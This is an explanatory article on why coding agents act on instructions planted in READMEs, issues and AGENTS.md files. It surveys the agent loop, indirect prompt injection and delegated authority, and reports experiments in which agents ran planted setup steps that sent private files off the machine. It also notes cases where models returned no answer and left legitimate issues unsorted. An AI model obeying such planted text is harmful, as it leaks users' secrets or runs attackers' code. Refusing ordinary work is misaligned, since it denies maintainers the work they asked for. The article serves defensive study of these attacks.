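# Why coding agents follow instructions found in repository text

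## What is a coding agent, and how does repository text reach the model?

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. A programmer describes a task in plain language, and the agent works on the project's files until it reports that the task is done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of the best known. The projects they work on are stored in repositories, which hold a program's code and its history. On hosting sites such as GitHub, repositories also hold discussion about the code. Much of a repository is prose. The README introduces the project and usually explains how to install it. Contributing guides give the project's rules for contributors, issues report bugs, and pull requests propose changes to the code. Many projects now add an agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, written specifically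 for coding agents.

All of this is repository text, and much of it is meant to be acted on. An agent that ignored it would install the wrong libraries and break the project's rules. But strangers can often add text to a repository too, and agents sometimes follow instructions that an attacker planted there. Any explanation has to start with what the model receives and in what form.

### The loop and the harness

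A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words, each with its own number) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file on its own. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and applies permissions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle for Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request and some standing material, then sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or use some other tool. The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

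In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user types one sentence asking Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success, without further input from the user.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the loop in two lines:

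Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; 𝒯)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

Cᵢ is the context, meaning the model's full input at round i. The model M picks tool calls Tᵢ from the available tools 𝒯, the harness executes them in the environment E, and the output is added to the context for the next round. (The union sign is a little loose because order matters. In Codex, each new prompt within a task normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one.) The second line implies that a file the agent opens in round 2 is still part of the input in round 20, unless the harness removes it.

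A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, but Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Right after the summary, according to Anthropic, the harness re-reads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited. A README can therefore return to the context even if the summary left out a warning the user gave early on.

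The harness also controls which of the model's requests are carried out. A Claude Code user can approve every file edit and shell command by hand. By default, recent versions use a classifier that reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed. A model can therefore request a harmful command that never runs, so "the agent obeyed" can mean either that the model requested the command or that the harness ran it.

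An agent's behaviour depends heavily on both the model and the harness, though it is hard to say in general how much each contributes. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software bugs, the larger model scores 62.4% according to OpenAI and 26% on the public leaderboard, which uses a different harness. In the logs of the poor runs, the model called an editing tool 860 times although nobody had given it that tool. It had learned to make these calls in training, but they failed in this harness. Likewise, a measurement of how often a model follows planted instructions applies to that model in a particular harness.

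### A README with three commands

Suppose a user downloads an unfamiliar project, starts an agent in its folder and types "set up this project and run its tests". The agent opens the README, which lists three commands. The first installs the libraries the project needs, and the third runs the tests. The second was planted by an attacker. It is listed as another setup step, and it downloads a program from outside the project and runs it. Many legitimate READMEs include similar commands.

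The model receives this episode as a list of messages. Each has a role label, a marker that tells the model whether the text comes from the system, the developer, the user, the model itself (the "assistant") or a tool. In Codex, to go by Bolin's account and simplify a little, the order is this:

| Step | Role label | What the message contains | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Standing instructions on how to behave and use tools | The agent's maker |
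| 2 | Developer | Which folders the agent may change, whether it has network access, when it must ask permission | The harness |
| 3 | User | The contents of agent instruction files, if there are any | The user or the project's maintainers |
| 4 | User | The current folder and the type of command line | The harness |
| 5 | User | The request to set up the project and run its tests | The user |
| 6 | Assistant | A tool call to display the README | The model |
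| 7 | Tool | The full text of the README, with all three commands | The maintainers and the attacker |
| 8 | Assistant | A tool call to run the first command | The model |
| 9 | Tool | Whatever that command printed | The program that ran |

The model then keeps making calls and receiving their output until it writes a closing message to the user. Whether the attack works depends on what the model does after reading the README. It can request the planted command, skip it, or stop and send the user a question.

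The standing instructions at the top are the system prompt. The agent's maker writes them once, for use in every session, to define what the agent is and how it should work. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code's system prompt always loads first and the user never sees it. It takes up 4,200 tokens in the page's sample session. Users typically cannot change a system prompt, as Li and colleagues note, although some harnesses let them adjust it through a configuration file.

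Model makers package tool output, the text a tool returns to the model, in different ways. OpenAI's newer interface gives it its own item type, Anthropic's puts it in a marked block inside a user message, and Google's has a separate "function result". He, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat all three as the same level in *When Context Gets Root*, arguing that a marked tool result is still a tool result however it is packaged.

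The README's label is correct, but it records only that a tool returned the text. The maintainers' two commands and the attacker's one are in the same message under the same label, and nothing in the format separates them. Even a model that read every role label perfectly would have to judge the three commands by their content.

### One stream of tokens

The harness stores the messages as separate objects, as the table shows, but the model receives them as one long sequence. Before each query, software joins the messages and adds special tokens that mark where each one starts and ends and which role it has. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, describes the chat in its guide *Chat templates* as "still just a sequence of tokens". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that an agent's model likewise receives system instructions, user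 queries, retrieved content and its own reasoning as a single continuous stream.

Hugging Face reports that if the software leaves out the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. These markers are conventions that a model learns, and they vary between models. For example, two chat models that different developers trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either model would perform far worse with the other's.

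Early chat formats marked the speakers with ordinary words, such as "human:" at the start of a line. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of Chinese models, notes that the same words appear in normal text, so a model may have trouble telling the two uses apart. Qwen's developers instead used special tokens that never occur in the text of the first training stage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a later format that uses special tokens to mark message boundaries and keywords to identify each message's author and recipient.

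Special tokens mark the boundaries between parts of the input, but they don't change the text inside those boundaries. An instruction to run the tests consists of the same tokens in a README as in the user's request, and the only formal difference is a marker somewhere earlier in the stream. By contrast, a program that queries a SQL database can send the query and a visitor's input separately, as a "parameterised query", so that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and only ever predicts the next token. The agency concludes that prompt injection may never be totally preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

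Role labels still affect the model, because training can teach it to treat text differently according to the marker in front of it. Model makers do train for this, ranking system text highest and tool output lowest. Mavrin came across the effect by accident. When he described the available tools in the developer message, as OpenAI's guide recommends, gpt-oss did not call them reliably. It did once he moved the same descriptions to the system message. The labels' influence depends on what the model learned in training, whereas the database engine's design guarantees its separation.

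### Files the harness loads and files the agent opens

Repository text reaches the model by two main routes. In the first, the harness loads some of it automatically, before the model produces its first token. Codex reads AGENTS.md files "before doing any work", according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, and Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md in its place, before the user types anything. Text loaded this way usually has a more authoritative label than tool output.

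The rest of the repository text enters the context through the model's tool calls. In the setup example, the model calls a tool to read the README because projects keep their setup instructions there, and the text comes back as tool output. The harness has no rule that requires this. Issues, pull requests and code comments mostly enter the same way.

A file's name does not determine which route it takes. He and colleagues classify text by how it first enters the model's input, since identical words can come in as an observation from a tool in one setting and as a loaded instruction in another. Some cases fall in between. Claude Code, for example, loads certain rule files when the agent opens a file they apply to, so the harness loads the rules in response to the model's choice of file. Li and colleagues examined twelve harnesses and found that some also gather the project's directory tree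 and its recent commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to each change), so even a folder name can be part of what the model reads.

### Indirect prompt injection and the attacker's position

Putting a command in a README for an agent to find is a case of indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the model will read while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application feeds a model web pages, emails or documents, anyone who can write those can also give the model instructions, without access to the application. They argued that this blurs the line between data and instructions, and showed that hidden text on a web page could steer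 Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

The same paper describes an attack through repository text. An attacker alters the public documentation of a popular package, a developer downloads the package, and the altered text enters the input of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed. Greshake and colleagues got this to work, but the result was very sensitive to context, and the planted text lost much of its effect inside larger programs. Copilot also used undisclosed rules to choose which snippets the model would see, and a person still had to accept the suggestion. Neither of these last two obstacles protects the user in the setup example. The agent opens the README because the task leads there, the file's text goes into the context, and the agent can run the commands itself wherever its permissions allow.

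The threat model used here assumes an attacker who can write text in the repository but controls neither the user's request nor the harness. If the attacker had much more power, there would be no puzzle to explain. The attacker might own the project, or might be an outsider who files an issue or gets a change to the documentation accepted. The attacker described by He and colleagues has similar limits, with no control over the models, the developer's instructions, the tool permissions or the sandbox (the enclosure that restricts what commands can touch), and initially no ability to run anything on the user's machine. Li and colleagues add that the user, the agent's vendor and the model's provider are all honest. They also consider a second kind of attacker, who publishes malicious tools or extensions for agents to install. That is a different problem, because this attacker supplies working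 parts of the agent rather than text for it to read.

Under these assumptions the attacker can only write text, so the model must act on that text for any harm to occur. In the setup example, the attack succeeds if the agent runs the planted command. The user never mentioned that command but did ask the agent to set up the project, and the README contains the project's setup instructions.

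## When should a coding agent follow text in a repository?

An agent that treated the contents of files as data, never as instructions, would not run the planted command in the setup example, but it would not run the two commands that the user needs either. It could summarise a README or a bug report, but it couldn't follow the installation steps or fix the bug.

The rule would also defeat the purpose of agent instruction files. The website for the *AGENTS.md* format suggests including setup commands, style rules and guidelines for pull requests. According to the site, an agent will try to run any checks listed in the file and fix failures before it finishes. One sample instruction is to add tests for the code the agent changes, "even if nobody asked".

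Whether a sentence counts as an instruction therefore depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines every message as having an instruction component (the behaviour it calls for) and a data component (what the model processes without acting on it), and the context determines which is which. In the paper's example, the same email calls for no action in one context and implies a directive to share project details in another. By this definition, the setup README has no instruction component when the user wants a summary, but it has one when the user wants the project installed.

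### Delegated authority

README text has only delegated authority, which it gains when the user explicitly or implicitly asks the agent to follow it. In an example from *AgentArmor* (2025), a user asks an agent to deploy a project according to its README, and the agent downloads code from an address that the README's author chose. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a request to implement a feature implicitly covers instructions in README and AGENTS files.

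Telling an agent to follow a document authorizes only some of the actions the document might request. A user who says "follow the README" lets its author choose which libraries to install and which command runs the tests. The user hasn't agreed to let that author read private keys, even though the request doesn't rule it out. A document also can't give itself authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) contrasts a permission checker's decision, which the system has told the agent to obey, with a document that only claims to contain an authoritative decision. Both reach the model as tool output, but only the checker's decision has authority.

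*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others specify the action but leave details to a file, such as paying the bill in a given document. The most open requests leave the action itself to the content, such as doing everything on a to-do list. "Set up this project" is close to this last kind. Attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases on the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. The tasks involved banking, messaging and travel rather than code, and the model is old, so the ordering matters more here than the percentages.

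Delegation also weakens defences that mark text as data. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes one such defence, and every attack that got past it came when the model had been explicitly told to use the marked text as instructions. The paper compares this to a server that runs whatever code a visitor types. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defence that suppresses injections by adjusting a model's internal activity, and reports that the pattern it targets was weak or absent when the legitimate context had given the text authority. A defence that looks for signs of injection may find none if the user told the agent to follow the document.

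### Three tests and four variants

To judge how far a delegation extends, an agent can apply three tests:

- **Authorship:** who could have written the text?
- **Request:** did the user ask, openly or by implication, for the agent to follow it?
- **Scope:** does the action stay within what the user asked for?

Suppose the user again types "set up this project and run its tests", and the attacker's line in the README is one of four possible lines. The authorship test can't distinguish between lines in the same file, because it attributes them all to the maintainers or anyone whose change they accepted. The version history shows which account added a line, but not how carefully anyone reviewed it. The other two tests are better at telling the four lines apart.

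| The attacker's line | Request | Scope | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that installs a library | Yes, by implication | Yes, if the project needs the library | Check the library's name and source, then run it |
| A style rule for code | Not for setup, though a request to edit code would imply it | It calls for no action during setup | Respect it if the agent has to change any code |
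| A command that sends a local file to an outside address | Doubtful: it is on the setup list, but setup rarely needs it | Almost never | Ask the user |
| An instruction unrelated to the task, such as promoting another product | No | No | Ignore it and tell the user |

An install command can pass all three tests and still carry out an attack, because the tests check whether the user authorised the installation, while the agent's mistake is about which package to trust. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes setup as a chain of delegations from the developer to the agent, to the project's files, and to the index that supplies the packages. No step in the chain checks that the package is the one the developer meant. In the paper's experiments, agents reliably caught blatant misspellings of package names but almost always missed packages from untrusted sources.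 An automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap.

If the user had made too broad a request, such as "do every step in the README", the file upload would clearly pass the request test, because the README itself would define the scope. The agent would then have to guess whether the user expected the upload, since some projects do send test reports to an outside service for good reasons.

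The test of who wrote the text can conflict with the test of whether it falls within the user's request. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug that an unknown person reported in an issue. If the agent judged text only by its author, it would never fix a bug reported by an outsider, even when the maintainer asked it to. The sample line about adding tests "even if nobody asked" raises the opposite conflict. If the user wrote that line in their own instruction file, they want the agent to follow it, although it goes beyond any single request. It seems reasonable to let a stranger's text guide the agent only within the request, and to let the user's own files add standing instructions.

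Even a trusted author cannot authorise everything. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of office scenarios in which the agent should carry out a request in one scenario and refuse the same request in the other. In some pairs, a verified colleague's document asks for an action both times, and only the session's listed permissions change. Without information about authors or permissions, ten leading models got both scenarios right in 5.8% of pairs, which is random variation because the two scenarios looked identical. With both kinds of information, they got both right in 49% of pairs. They still failed 37% of the authorised requests, and when they gave a reason, they most often said the data was sensitive. Models therefore apply permissions unreliably even when an access list determines the right answer, and a README comes with no such list.

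### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older version of this problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to change them, even though the user did not.

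Hardy traced the fault to a program running with "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler acted for the user when it wrote debugging output and for the operators when it wrote statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each write. Checking file names would not have helped, since the list of sensitive files kept changing and some users had legitimate reasons to write in that directory. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

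In the setup example, the agent is the deputy. It has the user's permissions and uses them on packages and addresses named in the README, whose author has none of those permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes from the comparison that, besides trying to block malicious text, developers should ask what authority that text could cause an agent to exercise.

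The analogy is limited because Hardy's compiler wrote statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A model has no such fixed points, since every tool call it makes can depend on everything in the context. David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike the classical kind, and advises developers to limit the damage. The cases also differ because Tymshare never wanted users to direct the compiler's power over its billing records, whereas the user of a coding agent does want the README's author to direct some of the agent's actions.

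Hardy also mentions a companion problem, the Trojan horse, which arises because a program gets the authority of whoever runs it. The third command in the README looks harmless, but it runs the project's tests, and that executes the project's code with the user's permissions. If the attacker owns the project, even perfect judgement about the README's wording will not protect the user.

### Who writes the text, and whose agent reads it

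READMEs and issues differ in who writes them and whose agents read them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that a project's maintainers write its README, and visitors' agents read it. An attack in a README harms a visitor, and usually requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue or comment, and the maintainers' agents read it, including those that sort bug reports and review code. An attack there harms the project. Nakibly and Babo call this second case the confused-deputy setting, because a stranger's text reaches an agent that may hold the project's access tokens.

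The division is not strict, because an outsider can get a change to a README accepted, as Bagmar and Saraf note, and maintainers also run coding agents on their own documentation. But it explains why wording alone cannot identify an attack. A project can configure its own sorting agent by telling it to skip an issue, but it is an attack when an outsider tells the same agent to skip a security check. Nakibly and Babo, whose census of GitHub found attacks in both places, though rarely, therefore define an attack by its victim.

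David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule works well for issues, because an agent that reads a stranger's bug report could post a comment, as the stranger can, but could not change the code or read the project's secrets. It is a poor fit for setup instructions, though. The README's author has no privileges on the user's machine, so the agent could not install anything.

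### Is a clean separation possible?

Some researchers think instructions and data can be separated in principle, provided that the harness enforces the separation by restricting the agent's actions and does not rely on the model to tell the two apart. On this view, only the user's request has authority. "Follow the README" is an instruction, and the README is data that the instruction refers to. The harness sets the permitted actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that text can influence which permitted action the agent takes but cannot add new ones.

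Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built one such harness, CapScope. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and stores the resulting permissions where the model cannot change them. The harness then checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. On five Python repair tasks, the attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 trials with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of three comparison systems. CapScope completed about as many repairs as the others, 68 of 75 compared with 68 to 72.

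Setup is a harder case than repair because the commands the agent needs are in the README, which the prediction step is not allowed to read. That step can predict that setup will involve installing packages, but a general permission to install packages also covers the attacker's package. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can misuse any authority the agent reading it already has.

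Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed separation can be right. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may pass. They apply the same questions to an agent's actions. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head approved it. The right response depends on whether the head really did. An agent that disregards all such claims will wrongly refuse requests that really were approved.

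Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine two situations that look identical to the agent after it has verified everything it can. In the first, the action is appropriate, and in the second, an attacker has produced the same evidence. The agent must act with the same probability p in both, so it wrongly holds back with probability 1 − p in the first and carries out the attack with probability p in the second. These two probabilities add up to 1, so reducing either one increases the other. The proof assumes such a pair exists. They say that whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, and that better verification would eliminate some pairs.

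Their experiments also show that agents can treat authority for one request as covering another, even without an attacker. Each of 100 email threads combined a request that the agent's principal had authorised with one that the principal had not. GPT-5.2 acted on the unauthorised request in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit statement that outside messages needed approval cut GPT-5.2's rate to 12% and the other two to zero. The setup README has a similar structure, with the attacker's command between two that the user wants. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) adds that any instruction in a README appears relevant to the task during installation.

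Each side handles some of the four variants well. Permissions set in advance can block a direct command to upload a file, along with many unrelated actions, however persuasive the text is. But they cannot distinguish a library the project needs from one the attacker chose, and a malicious library can send the file itself once the agent installs it. To judge the install command, the agent or harness needs evidence about that particular package, which neither the user's request nor a label on the README can provide.

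## How often do agents follow planted instructions?

Measured success rates for planted instructions range from zero to more than 90%. In one experiment, an agent setting up projects followed a planted line in the documentation in up to 85% of trials. In another, four of five models carried out none of 43 real attacks that people had left on GitHub. The experiments used different models and harnesses and very different texts, so both results can be right.

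### A planted setup step

Kao and colleagues, in *You Told Me to Do It*, ran an experiment very close to the setup example. To build a collection they named ReadSecBench, they took 500 READMEs from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added text to the setup or requirements section of each that would lead an agent to send a private file off the machine. One person inserted the text, and two others judged whether it looked plausible in that project's documentation. The main target was Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The agent had a terminal, file access and an open network connection.

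A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the private file reached an outside server run by the researchers. If the agent refused, skipped the step or uploaded a placeholder file, the attack counted as a failure. By this fairly strict measure, the attack success rate reached 85%.

The paper reports that figure as a maximum over several conditions, without specifying which one produced it. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives about 84% for planted steps worded as direct commands and about 91%, higher than the headline figure, for steps two links away from the README. The result covers one agent on one model, doing a task whose purpose was to follow the README. It doesn't estimate how often a developer will download a poisoned README, since the researchers poisoned every one the agent read. It also doesn't cover Codex or Claude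 Code, which have different harnesses and now run on newer models.

The agent followed planted instructions most often when they were worded as direct commands and least often when they were worded as suggestions, which its logs show it tended to treat as optional and skip. Steps presented as a team habit or a company policy fell in between. This is a little surprising, because a direct order to upload a private file ought to look more suspicious than a suggestion. The programming language, the position of the planted text in the file, and the share of the README it took up hardly mattered.

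The agent also followed links from the README to other documents and obeyed instructions it found there. To see how far this went, Kao and colleagues tried particular attacks seven times each at different distances from the README. Three of those attacks had the same purpose, getting a file off the machine:

| What the planted text asks for | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
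|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file to a server with a shell command | 6 of 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Upload the file through an application | 6 of 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Email the file to someone | 1 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Seven trials are too few to conclude much from any single cell. Over all distances, the shell command worked in 34 of 42 trials, the upload in 31 and the email in 8, although all three send the private file off the machine. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to treat email as risky but not file transfers. They also recommend letting agents follow at most one level of links, but their results don't support this limit, because attacks one link away worked at least as often as attacks in the README itself.

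Other companies' models were tested in a simulation, with a looser measure of success. Each model could call a set of functions, and the attack counted as successful if the model called any function that would leak data. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made such a call in 46% to 79% of trials. These rates aren't comparable with the 85%, because no file had to leave a machine, but they show that the behaviour isn't limited to one model. In a separate check, an open-source agent called OpenDevin found the right file and issued the right transfer command. The transfer failed only because the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

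Kao and colleagues also gave poisoned READMEs to 15 people, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds. Each read three files and marked any sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of the 45 reviews identified the planted instruction. In 24, the reader noticed nothing odd; in 18, the reader complained about grammar or phrasing; and in 3, the reader vaguely sensed something inappropriate but didn't find the planted text. The researchers deliberately left security out of the task, so the results show what a casual reader notices. A security reviewer might do much better. The instructions were in plain sight, although Help Net Security calls them hidden, and they went unnoticed because they looked like ordinary documentation.

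### Attacks found on GitHub

Those attacks were the researchers' own, but Nakibly and Babo looked for attacks that other people had planted. Their census covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026. They also checked the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. They searched for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives in full. Nearly all of what they found was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that do not appear on the page.

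Two language models screened the hidden text, and the researchers then removed anything that GitHub had copied in from a project's own templates. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. The second model had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks. The researchers agreed on 32 of them and found 11 more attacks among the items it had labelled differently.

The search found 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the findings came from projects coordinating their own agents. Most of the rest were instructions to contributors' agents about what to leave alone, or to automated reviewers about which language and tone to use. The READMEs contained four attacks, but only two were distinct, each appearing in a repository and in a renamed copy of it.

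The attackers had often studied the project they targeted. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project runs, usually the one that sorts new issues, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. Sixteen tried to get the agent to do an unrelated task, such as starring the attacker's other repositories. The remaining eight tried to make the agent give a false verdict, such as approving an issue that it should have checked.

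These counts cover only hidden text. The census would have missed every attack in ReadSecBench, because the planted setup steps are visible. It also leaves out agent instruction files, code and commit messages. The 47 attacks are therefore a lower bound, and they don't show how common the attack in the setup example is. Instruction files may well contain more attacks. In late October 2026 the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). That single campaign involved nearly as many poisoned files as the census found attacks. However, JFrog's figure counts repositories and doesn't show whether any agent followed the planted instructions.

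### Replaying the real attacks

To test whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models. Each model received the issue or pull request as the targeted agent would, with a short system prompt assigning it that agent's role. Fake tools recorded the model's tool calls without executing them. As a control, the researchers reran every item without the hidden comments, and counted an action only if the model took it with the comments present and not with them removed.

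The smallest and fastest model, gpt-5.6-luna, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. A larger OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, and three Claude models carried out none.

Zero out of 43 is a good result, but it doesn't prove immunity. A model that obeyed 7% of such attacks would resist all 43 about one time in twenty. Each model also gave only one response, so attacks that needed several steps had little chance to develop.

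The resistant models behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet returned none for 16. In those cases the attack failed, but the maintainer's issue also went unsorted. A few of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text had triggered them. Sonnet pointed out the injection in 24 cases. The larger OpenAI model did so in only three, and otherwise did its job as if the planted text weren't there.

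### Codex and Claude Code

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex and Claude Code on RedClaw-Bench, a benchmark of 330 cases released in October 2026. Thirty of the cases are standard indirect prompt injections, in which an email, file or web page tries to redirect the agent during the current session. Codex, running on GPT-5.4, followed the injected instructions in 7 of the 30 (23.3%), and Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 5 (16.7%).

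A difference of two cases is too small to rank the agents, which also ran on different models. Claude Code finished the user's task in 36.7% of these cases, compared with 70% for Codex, and an agent that gets less done may encounter fewer of the planted instructions.

A language model generated the benchmark's cases, and the researchers kept a case only if the attack had worked on a trial agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable model that they describe as having weaker safety training. The 23.3% and 16.7% are therefore the rates at which attacks that worked on one agent also worked on two others. An attack picked at random would presumably do worse. On AgentDojo, an older, widely used test of personal-assistant tasks, at most 1% of attacks succeeded against either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that test alone could have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

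The rates can be much higher when the planted text is in a file that the harness loads automatically. In the RedClaw-Bench cases where the attacker's instruction was already in that file, Codex carried it out 63.3% of the time from AGENTS.md, and Claude Code 13.3% of the time from CLAUDE.md. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an AGENTS.md file that the firm found in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. The file read like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented installing a malicious package as preparation for the user's task. In the firm's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (2026) gives a rate of about half for Claude Code. An agent started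 in a downloads folder picks up the file in the same way as one started in a repository.

An agent has refused planted instructions in at least one real attack. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacker replaced a project's AI configuration file to turn its automated reviewer, Claude Code, against the project. Claude Code recognised the injection and refused it within 82 seconds. Claude Code followed planted instructions in about half of one firm's tests and in 13.3% of a benchmark's cases, but not in this attack, so no single percentage describes how often an agent obeys.

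### Why the rates differ so much

The rate varies partly because models differ. The clearest evidence is the replay, in which all five models received the same attacks with the same prompts and tools. One complied 8 times and the others never did. The AgentDojo result suggests that models have also improved at resisting older kinds of attack. The 85% comes from a model that was about a year old when Kao and colleagues published, so it isn't a reliable estimate for today's agents, though their rate is not necessarily zero.

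The harness matters at least as much. RedClaw-Bench includes 150 cases in which outside content tries to get the agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own standing files, or to install a malicious extension, so that they will affect later sessions. Li and colleagues ran these cases on five general-purpose agent harnesses, three of them built with security in mind (NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw). In each column below, the model and the attacks stay the same and only the harness changes:

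| Harness | GPT-5.4: attack succeeded | GPT-5.4: user's task done | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: user's task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Nanobot | 52.7% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| NemoClaw | 37.3% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 57.3% | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 9.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% | 50.0% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the attack success rate from 62% to 6%, but also reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. Li and colleagues conclude that ZeroClaw and SeClaw both sacrifice functionality for security. That is true on average, but ZeroClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked most of the attacks and completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw did. The loss of functionality was more noticeable in the other half of the benchmark, where the attacker's text was already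 in place. There, ZeroClaw completed 64.0% of tasks and OpenClaw 81.3%. Within a single harness, the attack success rate also depended on the model. ZeroClaw's rate was 11.3% with GPT-5.4 and 63.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although that comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek because the researchers had selected attacks that worked on it.

The rest of the variation comes from the planted text, particularly how visible its harm is. Many of the attacks in the census openly ask an agent to print its secrets or accept a supposed system override. Recent models have probably been trained on many similar examples. Planted setup steps, however, can each look harmless. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a repository that Mozilla's 0DIN security team built in June 2026. It had no obviously malicious content, but its routine setup steps could lead Claude Code to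 fetch and run a program that gave the attacker remote access to the developer's machine. This demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, but it shows that the text an agent reads need not contain anything worth refusing. Bagmar and Saraf's result for packages from untrusted sources suggests the same.

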